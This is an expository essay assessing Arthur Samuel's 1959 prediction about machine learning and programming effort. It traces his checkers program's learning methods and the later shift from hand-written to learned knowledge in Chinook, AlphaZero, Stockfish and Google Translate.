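# Arthur Samuel's 1959 prediction that machine learning would remove much of the need for detailed programming

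## What Samuel predicted and how he later judged it

Arthur Samuel (1901–1990) was an American engineer who worked on vacuum tubes at Bell Laboratories, moved to the University of Illinois after the war and joined IBM in 1949. He was a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program improves at a task through data or experience, without a person rewriting it. He used checkers (draughts) as his test case. The AI Magazine obituary *Arthur Samuel* credits him with the best work from 1949 through the late 1960s on making computers learn.

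Samuel described his checkers program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a paper published in the IBM Journal in July 1959. On its first page, he predicted that programming a computer to learn from its own experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort."

Samuel worded the prediction cautiously. "Eventually" sets no date, and "much of" leaves a remainder whose size he did not estimate. "This" refers to the previous sentence, on specifying methods in exact detail, so he was forecasting a decline in that kind of programming. Somebody would still have to write the program that learns. He expected effort, meaning people's time and money, to shrink, which is different from having fewer hand-written rules or less code. A program may learn rules that nobody wrote down and still contain a great deal of written code, and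 a program with very little code may have taken years to make. Samuel was even more guarded at the end of the paper, where he concluded only that learning schemes "may eventually be economically feasible" for real-life problems.

### The argument behind the sentence

Samuel argued that people do a very large amount of work that demands little intellect but involves some learning. The computers of 1959 already had enough speed and data-handling capacity to use learning techniques, but people's grasp of the basic principles was "still rudimentary". Without those principles, programmers had to specify the method for such work "in minute and exact detail", which was slow and expensive. He expected that finding the principles would make much of this detail unnecessary.

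If the computers were good enough, then only ignorance stood in the way, and research could remove it. Samuel held for decades that they were good enough. In 1962 he wrote that "the limitation is not in the machine but in man", and in 1983 he still thought that engineers could build a telephone translation system at once "if we only knew how". His claim is hard to test, because when nobody manages to write a program, either the programmers or the hardware could be at fault.

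### What detailed programming involved

In a 1983 conference talk, *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel recalled starting on checkers at Illinois in the late 1940s. He was programming a computer that nobody had yet built, and he made up its instruction set as he needed it. Computer instructions at the time were numbers, with one part standing for an operation, such as adding, and another giving the storage cell that held the data. Samuel wrote them "directly in octal", the base-eight digits used as shorthand for binary codes, and assigned a fixed memory location to every variable himself. Nobody had yet invented the assembler, a program that lets people use short names for operations and storage cells and translates them into numbers. Without one, a programmer who moved a single item of data had to find and correct every instruction that referred to it.

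At IBM he rewrote the whole program, first for an interim design called the Defense Calculator and then for the IBM 701. Once assemblers became available, he had to write a "disassembler" to turn his working octal code back into names.

Names made the code readable but did not remove the detail. Samuel printed a fragment of his later program for the IBM 704, which finds every piece that can step forward to the right:

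| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| CLA EMPTY | load a word that has a 1 for each empty square |
| ALS 4 | shift that word four places to the left |
| ANA FA | keep a 1 only where the side to move also has a forward-moving piece |
| STO RF | store the result under the name RF |

These four lines depend on a layout Samuel had devised beforehand. A 704 word had 36 binary digits. He gave 32 of them to the playing squares and numbered them so that a step forward to the right always added four and a step forward to the left added five. He left three positions off the board so that a shift could not carry a piece round the edge. He also replaced most multiplications with shifts to save time, and counted digits by looking them up in a table of 256 words. All of this serves only to produce legal moves quickly, not to play checkers well.

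Programming was also expensive. John Backus, who led the IBM group that developed the programming language FORTRAN, wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that around 1954 the programmers at a computer centre cost at least as much as the computer. Debugging took up a quarter to half of the computer's time. He estimated that programming and debugging together made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a centre.

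Backus tried to reduce that cost with a compiler, without using machine learning. A compiler is a program that translates formulas and commands, written in a notation close to ordinary mathematics, into machine instructions. IBM released the FORTRAN compiler to every 704 installation in April 1957, two years before Samuel published his paper on work that used the same model of computer. The compiler had taken about 18 man-years to write. In *Automatic Programming*, Backus (1958) gave an example in which six statements find the largest of a thousand computed quotients. He estimated that FORTRAN had cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter, and that it produced over half of the instructions at about sixty installations. These are the developer's own estimates, but even a much smaller saving would have been large.

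FORTRAN reduced programming effort without machine learning. Its users still had to know the method and write out its steps in order, but the compiler handled storage addresses and the bookkeeping of loops. Programmers in any later decade spent far less effort on a given task than Samuel did in 1949, and much of that saving came from compilers and the languages that followed FORTRAN. This makes his prediction harder to judge, because only the savings that came from machine learning support it.

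### Two routes to learning

Samuel distinguished sharply between two ways of making a machine learn. He called one the neural-net approach, in which a network of randomly connected switches is trained by reward and punishment. He thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but not soon, because the networks that people could then build or simulate were tiny compared with animal nervous systems. In a footnote, he recalled that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm, and added that extending the comparison to the random nets of the day would be unfair to the worm.

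The other way was to write a structured program that could learn "only certain specific things". Samuel judged this much more efficient and possible with the machines he had, but somebody had to reprogram it for each new application. He chose this approach for his checkers program.

That choice limits what the prediction could mean in the short run. If every new task needs a new learning program, people are spared working out some of the rules, but they still have to design what the program can learn and write all the code around it. Saving effort across many tasks at once would require something like the general-purpose machine, which Samuel had just said was a long way off. By his own account, his premise that computers were already good enough held for the structured programs but not for the nets.

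Samuel returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he again set the study of random nets apart from work on search, planning, learning and the like. The essay also gives a general recipe for learning, which the blog post *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021) reproduces. The recipe starts with a program whose behaviour depends on weights, numbers that fix how much each consideration counts. It adds an automatic test of how well the current weights perform and a mechanism that alters them to improve performance. Samuel thought it was clear that the whole procedure could be made "entirely automatic". A person then has to supply the test and the mechanism, but no longer the weights. The recipe is not specific to checkers, or to structured programs rather than nets.

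### The forecast for 1984

Samuel's 1959 prediction had no deadline. He gave one in 1964, in *The Banishment of Paper-Work*, a New Scientist essay on what computers would be like twenty years later. He assumed they would be 100 to 1,000 times as fast, much smaller and much cheaper, with large memories. He also predicted that two basic problems would be solved by then. One was learning, and the other was how people had to give computers instructions, since "one cannot converse with a computer".

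Samuel later recalled expecting people to converse with computers by stating what they wanted done. The computer would ask about anything unclear and then report what it intended to do. He expected programming as it was done in the 1950s to disappear. This goes well beyond his 1959 prediction that learning would remove "much of" the detailed programming effort, and it depends on two advances rather than the one his 1959 argument needed.

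Other predictions in the essay have held up well. In the extract in Gizmodo's *This IBM Scientist Predicted Netflix Before The Internet Even Existed*, Samuel predicts that people will be able to call up any film ever made on a terminal at home, for a fee.

Samuel assessed his own forecast in the 1983 talk, which he gave at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence when he was 81. He said the hardware had developed more or less as he had predicted, but he had been "completely wrong" to believe that learning and conversation "would be solved in twenty years". He still considered these the two most basic problems. Solving them, he explained, meant that ignorance would no longer keep people from applying machine learning and human-computer communication to real-world problems, and the field was "still some distance" from that goal.

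Samuel's main evidence was a statement in *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, a three-volume survey of the field, that "in general, learning is not noticeable in AI systems." He acknowledged that the third volume gave learning 188 of the Handbook's roughly 1,300 pages, and that much of the research was good. His complaint was about programs in practical use, where the fashion was for expert systems, in which people write specialists' knowledge into the program as rules. He did not count this transfer of knowledge as machine learning, and he called much of the work on it application engineering rather than research. He was also embarrassed that the Handbook spent so many pages on his own checkers work, which he thought others should have overtaken long before.

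One sentence from a handbook and a page count are weak evidence about a whole field. But Samuel's judgment is more credible because it went against his own forecast, and the success of expert systems supports it. In 1983, the most visible way to make a program more capable was to have people write more knowledge into it.

Samuel thought machine learning had lagged because research on it lacked vigour. In an April draft of the talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, he began a list of causes with the universities, where he said graduate students chose topics that would earn a degree quickly and overloaded professors had little time for long projects. He also saw signs of a revival. He knew that others could say he had underrated the difficulty of the problems, but he answered only by repeating that his predictions were nearly as far from coming true as in 1963, which doesn't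 explain why they had failed. Computers had become up to a thousand times faster without machine learning taking hold. This fits his view that knowledge was the bottleneck, but it fits equally well with the view that the increase in speed was far too small.

In the talk, Samuel linked his two problems, communication and learning. Engineers had tried to ease communication with menus, with programs that ask the user questions, and with speech recognition. Samuel doubted that any of this would be enough until people treated communication itself as a learning problem. He pointed out that we ask how a child learns to talk, not how to store in its brain everything it will need for talking. He thought a computer would likewise have to learn language, and that researchers had to tell it how to learn, which "we have failed to do". The language models that now write programs on request did learn language,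 by training on text.

Samuel made detailed forecasts about home and pocket computers in the year 2000, but he declined to predict the state of AI research and left that to his listeners.

### The definition that carries his name

Many people know Samuel for a different sentence, which defines machine learning as the field that gives computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". McCormick (2013), in notes on lectures by the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng, credits it to "Arthur Samuel (1959)". The course video *What is machine learning?* describes the definition only as "attributed to" him. The phrase "explicitly programmed" does not occur in the 1959 paper or the 1983 talk.

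An older form of the line is a question that the computer scientist John Koza put near the front of a set of tutorial slides in 2004: "How can computers learn to solve problems without being explicitly programmed?" Koza, who developed genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by selection and recombination, too marked the line as "attributed to" Samuel. Writers on genetic programming had been linking such questions to Samuel since the 1990s, and at least one text called its version a paraphrase. Koza's slides also contain a quotation about getting machines "to exhibit behavior" that would pass for intelligent in humans, which matches a sentence of the 1983 talk almost word for word. He therefore seems to have worked partly from Samuel's own text. A paraphrase of the 1959 prediction was probably repeated without being labeled as one until it became a definition, but this is tentative.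 It is unclear who first wrote it.

The difference affects how one judges Samuel. If the definition is read literally, every hand-written rule counts against a learning program. His 1959 sentence is compatible with such rules, provided that people spend much less effort writing them.

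## How the 1959 checkers program learned, and how much was written by hand

Samuel's checkers program contained many hand-written rules, and its learning depended on them. He had a version playing on the IBM 701 in 1952, rewrote it for the 704 in 1954 and finished the first version that learned in 1955. By 1959 he had separately tested rote learning and learning by generalization.

### How the program chose a move

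With or without learning, the program chose its moves by look-ahead search. It worked out every legal move, then every reply, and so on, with each move or reply counting as one ply. Samuel estimated that exploring a whole game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, so the program had to stop early and estimate how good the position was. It usually looked at least three ply ahead and went further when a capture was pending, but never beyond 20. Choosing a move took about 30 seconds.

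The estimate came from an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position. Samuel mostly used a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature, the difference between the two sides in a measurable property such as the number of squares a side can move to. Each w is the weight of the corresponding feature. The piece-advantage term compares the material on each side, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces.

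The program chose a move by working backwards from the scores of the positions it found, assuming that each side would pick its own best move. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions that score +5 and −3 for the program, while the replies to move B lead to +1 and +2. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −3, so A is worth −3, even though it could lead to the highest score. B is worth +1, so the program plays B. Samuel called this "backing up" the scores.

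### Rote learning

In rote learning, the program stored positions with their backed-up scores and looked them up in later games. This saved computing time, but the main benefit was a deeper search. Suppose the program always searches three ply ahead and has stored a position with a score backed up from three ply further on. If a search in a later game ends at that position, the program uses the stored score instead of a fresh estimate, so its choice is based on six ply rather than three. It then stores the new six-ply score, which a later game may extend to nine.

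Samuel had to add several things by hand before this worked. Two kings against one is nearly always a win, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move led to a known win and the scores didn't favor moves that made progress. Samuel therefore had the program reduce a score slightly for every ply it was backed up, which made a near win worth more than a distant one. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction". He also wrote a forgetting procedure that deleted stored positions once their age passed a limit. A position's age increased as play went on and was halved each time the position was used.

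Samuel still chose the weights himself in this version. He tested several sets on published games by strong players (book games) and settled on a formula with four terms. The program then played itself and many people, including some masters, and followed book games, until its tape held about 53,000 positions. It learned to play the opening very well and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" and definitely not an expert. He thought it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game much better, which would have taken far too much machine time.

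Rote learning is therefore weak evidence for the prediction. A stored score doesn't help with a position that differs by a single piece, and every score on the tape came from weights Samuel had picked himself.

### Learning by generalization

Learning by generalization adjusts the weights, so that experience carries over to new positions. Samuel supplied 38 features, with 16 active at any time and 22 in reserve. He kept the piece-advantage term separate, and the program could not change it.

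The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha's adjustments were going in the wrong direction and a drastic change was needed.

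Alpha could not wait for the end of the game to find out whether its weights were any good. Samuel's solution relied on the fact that a score backed up from several moves ahead is usually more reliable than a direct estimate, even when both come from the same formula. Alpha saved its estimate of each position and, at its next turn, compared this with the backed-up score of the position it had reached:

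delta = backed-up score now − score saved at the previous turn

A positive delta suggested that Alpha's estimate of the earlier position had been too low, so the features that had counted in the position's favour should have had more weight and those that had counted against it less. A negative delta suggested the opposite.

The program did not apply these corrections to the weights directly. For each feature it kept a running correlation, C, between −1 and +1, which recorded how consistently the sign of the feature's contribution matched the sign of delta. The update was

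new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

where s is +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they disagreed. N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256 as the program gained experience of the feature. Take a feature with C = 0.40 and N = 16. If the signs agree, C rises by 0.60/16, to 0.4375. If they disagree, it falls by 1.40/16, to 0.3125. With N at 256, agreement would raise C only to about 0.402, so one odd move could not do much damage to a well-tried feature. The feature with the strongest correlation received the maximum weight and the others received smaller ones. If a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the sign of that feature's weight.

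The program also replaced weak features. After each move, it put a mark against the active feature with the lowest correlation. When a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top.

The program improved its scoring formula by making it agree with its own later scores, which is somewhat circular. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that the program might settle on terms that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so delta would always be zero and the program would learn nothing about checkers. All the learning therefore depended on one small piece of hand-written knowledge, the fixed piece-advantage term, which prevented this and set the program's goal. With that term's sign reversed, the program would have learned to get better and better at "give-away"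 checkers.

Researchers now use the term bootstrapping for learning from one's own later estimates. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls the learned scoring perhaps the most impressive part of the program, though the program was a relatively weak player. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that self-play, learned evaluation and tree search were all present in the 1950s.

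### The two series of games

Samuel began the first series with an arbitrary choice of 16 features, all with equal weights. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games against Beta and lost the other 12. It played extremely poorly in the first seven games and rather badly in the next seven. Some fairly good amateurs who tried the program during the third set of seven found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were describing it as "a better-than-average player". Yet Alpha lost five of its last seven games. Its results against Beta are a poor measure of strength because Beta usually played with weights that Alpha had recently used.

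The learning was also erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them held it again later with their signs reversed. Samuel looked for the causes and changed the procedure himself. Bad moves by the opponent had often led Alpha to adjust its weights wrongly, so he made it respond less strongly to a positive delta. The program had been introducing new features too often and letting them dominate on too little evidence, so he cut the rate from one every eight moves to one every 32. Alpha had also been giving credit to spectacular moves and not to the quiet ones that set them up, so he let it compare positions further apart. Finally, he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights.

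In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing this directly with the earlier result, because Beta now copied Alpha less often, partly by design and partly because of a programming error. The first 13 or 14 games showed that many features had started with the wrong sign, but after 31 or 32 the weights were becoming relatively stable. Samuel cautioned that he had not run enough games to show that the procedure was completely stable, or that it would necessarily find the best features and weights.

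### What people still wrote

An appendix to the 1959 paper gives the approximate size of each part of the program:

| Part of the program | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Basic checkers playing | 1,100 |
| Input, checking of moves and output | 1,400 |
| Starting and ending games | 600 |
| Loading, generating tables and similar tasks | 850 |
| Statistics and analysis | 700 |
| Rote learning | 1,500 |
| Learning by generalization | 650 |
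| **Total** | **6,800** |

Learning added 2,150 instructions to the 4,650 that did everything else. The program as a whole was longer because it could learn.

Through learning by generalization, the program, rather than Samuel, chose 16 features from the list of 38 and set the size and sign of their weights. Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. He was not a very good player and could hardly have found those weights by thinking about the game. This supports the most important part of his prediction, that a programmer can leave out details he doesn't know and let the program find them.

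People devised all the features. One counted empty squares with three or more of a side's pieces around them, and another checked whether a side still held two key squares on its back row. Samuel could not define some concepts that experts seemed to use, so he could not program them. He also tried several abstract ways of scoring positions that ignored the usual ideas about checkers, but none worked. He had found no satisfactory way to have the program invent its own features, which was the obvious next step.

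Samuel deliberately gave the program no standard openings or other human advice about how to play, which makes its improvement better evidence for learning. But he did not measure how much effort learning had saved. He had worked on the subject in his spare time for some years, and much of that work went into the learning procedures. For a single game, learning quite possibly required more programming than it saved. The saving would have to come from using the same procedures on other problems, which he had not yet tried.

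### The Nealey game

The program became famous for one game in 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. Samuel had arranged the game for an anthology of artificial intelligence research. The obituary *Arthur Samuel* describes Nealey as the state champion, ranked fourth in the nation. Nealey wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending.

Neither account is well supported. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a reanalysis by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who checked the game with Chinook, his own much stronger checkers program. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had not played in the leading tournaments. The game was even until he moved the last piece guarding his back row, which gave the program a free king. The program later made a "terrible blunder" of its own, a move Samuel had praised as masterly, but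 Nealey missed the chance to draw.

In a rematch of six games by mail, Nealey won one and drew five. The program fared worse against the best players. In 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four of his mail games, as Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), though the program drew one hurried game across the board. At the 1966 world championship match it played four games each against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight, according to the University of Alberta page. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the program at amateur level around the 1970s. Many people still came to believe computers had solved checkers, and Schaeffer blames the Nealey game for discouraging researchers from working on it for decades.

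### Signature tables

By 1967 Samuel had identified a basic fault in the weighted sum. It gives each feature the same weight in every position, but a strong back row, for example, may matter more or less depending on who controls the centre. His remedy was the signature table, which built on a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. A table covers a small group of features and has a separate entry for every combination of their values. With five features that can each be −1, 0 or +1, there are 3^5 = 243 combinations, and the program learns a value for each. In the later versions, the results from several tables went into further tables, and a final table gave the score.

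The program now learned mainly from book games, using a stock of about 250,000 positions. Samuel measured how well it ranked the moves that the books recommended, with the formula

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

L counts the alternatives the program rated below the book move, and H counts those it rated equal to it or higher. After about 174,000 moves, the signature tables reached 0.48, while the weighted sum had levelled off at 0.26. This test used almost no look-ahead, so it shows a clear gain in the learned judgment itself.

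The new method also required people to make more decisions, including which features to use, how many values each could take, how to group them, how to arrange and size the tables, and how to fill entries for combinations that rarely came up. A learning run took about ten hours, so Samuel had not been able to optimise any of these choices. He had also written elaborate new search routines by hand. He remarked that it would be nice to have the computer learn how to search, but nobody had found a practical way.

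The features were still "a man-generated list". Samuel had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they mostly could not explain what they knew, least of all in terms he could program. Getting the program to generate its own features remained as distant "as it seemed to be in 1959".

### The Duke match and the unpublished epilogue

On 7 May 1977, Samuel's program played two games at once against a program by Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott of Duke University, with people relaying the moves by telephone. Jensen and Truscott had put as much human knowledge of checkers into their program as they could. Samuel's program instead used a list of features, whose weights it had worked out from published master games.

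The Duke program seemed to have a possible win in both games when time ran out. The Chess Programming Wiki, in *Eric Jensen*, records the match as a Duke victory. Samuel (1977), in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, was less sure. Later analysis suggested that one game might still be a draw. In the other, his program had gone wrong early, apparently because it followed a faulty move in its stored book games. He was also running a 1970 version, originally set to take five minutes a move, and had cut that to about 22 seconds on a newer computer. The hand-written program had the better positions, but two unfinished games between programs of such different ages are weak evidence of which approach was better. Samuel wanted a rematch, and still believed that a program would need some form of machine learning to beat every opponent.

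He criticized his own methods much more harshly in a third checkers paper, which he never published. In the 1983 draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he wrote that his hopes for the signature tables "were never realized". Even players below master level had found the program's weaknesses and steered it into positions that it played very badly. In a 1980 version with the same title, he had already traced flaws in the earlier work to two untenable assumptions.

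Samuel's main complaint was that when a move turned out well or badly, the program had to reward or penalise all the features more or less indiscriminately, so only the average over a great many moves pushed the weights in the right direction. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had any essential merit. That may be too harsh, because the weights did improve and nobody had to work them out. But the method did need an enormous number of examples to learn a fairly short list of numbers.

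In the draft, Samuel also expected better hardware to eliminate much of the work that programmers then did to get around limits on speed and memory. Like FORTRAN, better hardware would reduce detailed programming without any machine learning.

For checkers, Samuel now wanted to get knowledge from the masters. Asking them to justify their moves had failed, because there is often no best move, only several that are less bad than the rest. He proposed asking them instead why the rejected moves were bad, which they could often answer at once. He would then store their reasons in the computer, which by his own standard was not machine learning.

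## Learned and hand-written knowledge in game programs and translation

Chinook, the first program to win a world championship in checkers, relied on knowledge that people had written into it. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began developing it in 1989. In 1977, Samuel had still expected that no program would beat all comers without some form of machine learning.

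### Chinook's hand-written knowledge

Chinook scored positions much as Samuel's program had, with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces, kings and trapped kings. Its creators chose the features and spent five years adjusting the weights by hand. They also gave it a library of openings from games between grandmasters. By 1994 it searched at least 19 ply ahead, while Samuel's program in 1959 usually searched three.

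Chinook also had databases that gave the correct result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion positions. The team used a computer to work out these results from the rules. The databases resembled Samuel's rote learning, but they stored exact results instead of estimates. When a search reached one of these positions, Chinook could use the stored result instead of its evaluation function.

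In 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, beat Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. After six draws in the 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness, so Chinook took the title without winning a game. It later defended the title. When it retired in 1997, it was rated 200 points above the best human player, a gap that corresponds to scoring about 75% of the points. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

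Samuel was therefore wrong that checkers at this level needed learning. Faster computers and deeper search made up for much of what he had hoped a program would learn. But his 1959 prediction was about effort, and Chinook took a lot of it. The program had roughly 50,000 lines of code and required five years of adjusting weights, the kind of work he expected learning to remove.

### Learning the same weights

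In 1990 Schaeffer and his colleague Paul Lu had tried to automate this work using the chess machine Deep Thought's method of fitting weights to experts' moves. Nothing they tried matched the weights they had set by hand, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*.

*Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* (Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila, 2001) reports a later, successful attempt to learn Chinook's weights. It used temporal-difference learning, which moves an earlier prediction towards a later one. Samuel's delta is an early form of the same idea. Developers of game programs had doubted that learned weights could compete with the best hand-tuned ones, and the only world-class program that had used the method successfully was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. Its neural network learned from about 1.5 million games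 against itself.

Chinook used a variant called TD-Leaf. Veness, Silver and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (2009), set out how it differs from Samuel's method. Samuel's delta compared a direct estimate with a backed-up score, whereas TD-Leaf compares two backed-up scores. It corrects the estimate of the position at the end of the line of play that the earlier search thought best, because the earlier backed-up score came from there. For a weighted sum, the basic correction is

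change in weight = step size × (later score − earlier score) × value of the feature

Suppose the earlier search gave a score of +1.0 and the next one gives +0.4. If a feature has the value 3 in the final position of the earlier line and the step size is 0.01, the feature's weight falls by 0.018. Samuel's program recorded only whether signs agreed, whereas this rule also uses the size of the error.

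*Reinforcement Learning of Local Shape in the Game of Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2007) reports that Chinook played as well with weights learned by self-play as the hand-tuned version did. Experts had spent five years tuning that version. This is an unusually clean test of Samuel's idea, since only the source of the weights changed.

But people had still done important parts of the work. The experiment kept an ordinary piece and a king at the values human experts had set, much as Samuel had fixed his piece-advantage term. The learning procedure also started from features that Chinook's creators had chosen, and finding good features may well have been the harder part. The result shows that programmers could have avoided the tuning, but not that they could have avoided designing the whole evaluation function.

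### Removing more of the hand-written part

Starting with hand-set piece values mattered a good deal in chess. The chess program KnightCap reached master level with TD-Leaf when it started from human experts' piece values, but it never got beyond weak amateur play when it started from zero or random weights. Its developers also had to discard training examples in which the opponent blundered, a problem Samuel had met too.

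Veness and colleagues got around both difficulties in a chess program called Meep. Their method, TreeStrap, corrects the estimates of positions throughout the search tree using the scores from that same search, rather than waiting for the next turn. A blunder by the real opponent therefore does much less harm to the learning. They replaced the hand-written evaluation function of an existing engine with a weighted sum of 1,812 features, whose weights started as small random numbers.

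They compared the methods on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, where a lead of 300 to 500 points means winning about 85% to 95% of the time. They set the untrained program at 250. After training by self-play, TD-Leaf reached 1,068 and the best version of TreeStrap 2,157. These ratings apply only within their own tournament, but Veness and colleagues also tested Meep online against people, and it played at master level. Meep had learned every weight, including the values of the pieces, but its features still came from familiar chess concepts such as pawn structure and king safety.

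Go was harder because nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for it. Developers of commercial Go programs spent many years writing patterns of stones into databases by hand. Silver and colleagues' program listed every possible arrangement of stones in small rectangles of the board, up to three by three, and learned a weight for each. With some added information about how easily the stones could be captured, the program had about 1.5 million weights. A person chose the sizes of the rectangles but did not have to think of the patterns.

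In 2007, the program, which used automatic features, reached a rating of 1,210 on a server for Go games on a small nine-by-nine board. Simple programs with little built-in knowledge were rated 700 to 850, and the strongest about 1,860. All the programs rated above it used sophisticated search or complex hand-written knowledge of Go.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero in 2017. The program learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to study and no hand-written evaluation function. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero uses both to choose which lines of play to search further.

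The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nearly random too. After a game, training reduces the error

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and π is the share of its effort that the search gave to each move. The full formula adds a small penalty for large weights. The (z − v)² part makes the network better at predicting who will win, and the rest makes it prefer the moves that the search preferred. A better network then makes the search better, which supplies better examples for the next round.

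AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, while Samuel's program had only its piece-advantage term to guide its learning, which Veness and colleagues consider a handicap. In a 1,000-game chess match, AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading engine with a hand-written evaluation function, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn.

People still wrote the rules into the program so that it could generate legal moves and recognise the end of a game. They also designed the search and the network, decided how to represent positions and moves for the network, and wrote the code that ran the training on thousands of specialised processors. Nearly all of this work concerned the rules or the method of learning, whereas Samuel's features and Chinook's five years of tuning supplied knowledge of how to play well.

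DeepMind also used essentially the same learning method for all three games. Samuel had expected to reprogram his kind of learning program for each new application, but most of DeepMind's work carried over from one game to the next. DeepMind still had to supply each game's rules and an encoding of its board, and use an enormous amount of computing.

### Stockfish deletes its evaluation function

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, is a better test of how far learning can replace hand-written code, because its volunteer developers kept both kinds of evaluation for three years and measured the difference. In 2020 they added a small neural network of a type called NNUE, which runs quickly on an ordinary processor because it recalculates little after each move. They kept the old hand-written evaluation, called "classical", but stopped developing it.

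The classical evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written as code and tuned over many test games. The network works from basic inputs such as piece positions. The classical version was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to the project's wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. With a gap of that size, the stronger side scores about 81% of the points.

In July 2023 the developers deleted the classical evaluation. In the accompanying message, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they wrote that it made up roughly 25% of Stockfish's code. They had hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but had not. They still thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind.

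Deleting the classical evaluation barely weakened Stockfish, which by then used it only for positions where one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. The copy of the message in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) gives results from three test runs of 100,000 games each. Without the classical evaluation, Stockfish lost between 1.7 and 2.35 Elo points. In the worst run, it won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew the rest, scoring 49.7% of the points.

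In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 replaced the chess engine's remaining hand-written evaluation code with a second, smaller neural network. Its developers described the engine's evaluation as fully neural from then on. The release gained up to 27 Elo points over the previous one, but the gain came from all its changes, including two updates to the main network, so it doesn't show that deleting the hand-written code made the engine stronger.

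This is strong evidence that learning can replace expert rules, even very good ones. It is weaker evidence that learning reduces programming effort. The remaining three-quarters of the engine included a search that people had refined for many years and continued to refine. In 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* acknowledged that the network had also required changes to the project's Fishtest testing system and the infrastructure around it. The developers maintain a separate program, written in C++ and Python, just to train networks. The 25% figure covers only the engine and does not account for this additional code.

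Stockfish's developers still use trained networks and have not gone back to a hand-written formula. For Stockfish 18, released in 2026, they trained networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The release also has a new network design that takes threats between pieces as inputs. People chose those inputs, which is a modest return to designing features by hand, but the network still learns how much each threat matters.

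### Google Translate

Unlike the rules of a game, the rules of translation can't be written down completely, and there is no final score to measure success. Google launched Translate in 2006. Until 2016 its main method was phrase-based statistical translation, in which a program learns from existing translations how short phrases correspond, then assembles sentences from those phrases. Engineers built many separate components to match the phrases, reorder them and choose between the possible results.

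The old system was therefore already a product of machine learning. Replacing it with a neural network tests Samuel's prediction differently from replacing Stockfish's expert rules. Google replaced a learned system that had a great deal of engineering around it with one that learned more of the task at once. The new network took a whole sentence as input and produced the translation, and training adjusted all its parts together.

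The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) reported that Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, had begun a "gut renovation" of Translate less than a year earlier. The service had more than 500 million users by then. Google started with Chinese to English, a notoriously difficult pair. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* announced that the network was handling all of the roughly 18 million translations a day in that direction. In Google's own tests, in which people compared translations of simple, isolated sentences, the network made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system.

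Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, said in 2017 that about 500 lines of code had replaced about 500,000 in Google Translate. The larger number was for the phrase-based translation code, and the smaller one was for the neural model as written in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The smaller number leaves out TensorFlow's own code, which is far longer than 500 lines. It also leaves out the work of collecting and cleaning the training text, and the app and servers that deliver translations. People often repeat the comparison as if the whole of Translate had shrunk a thousandfold.

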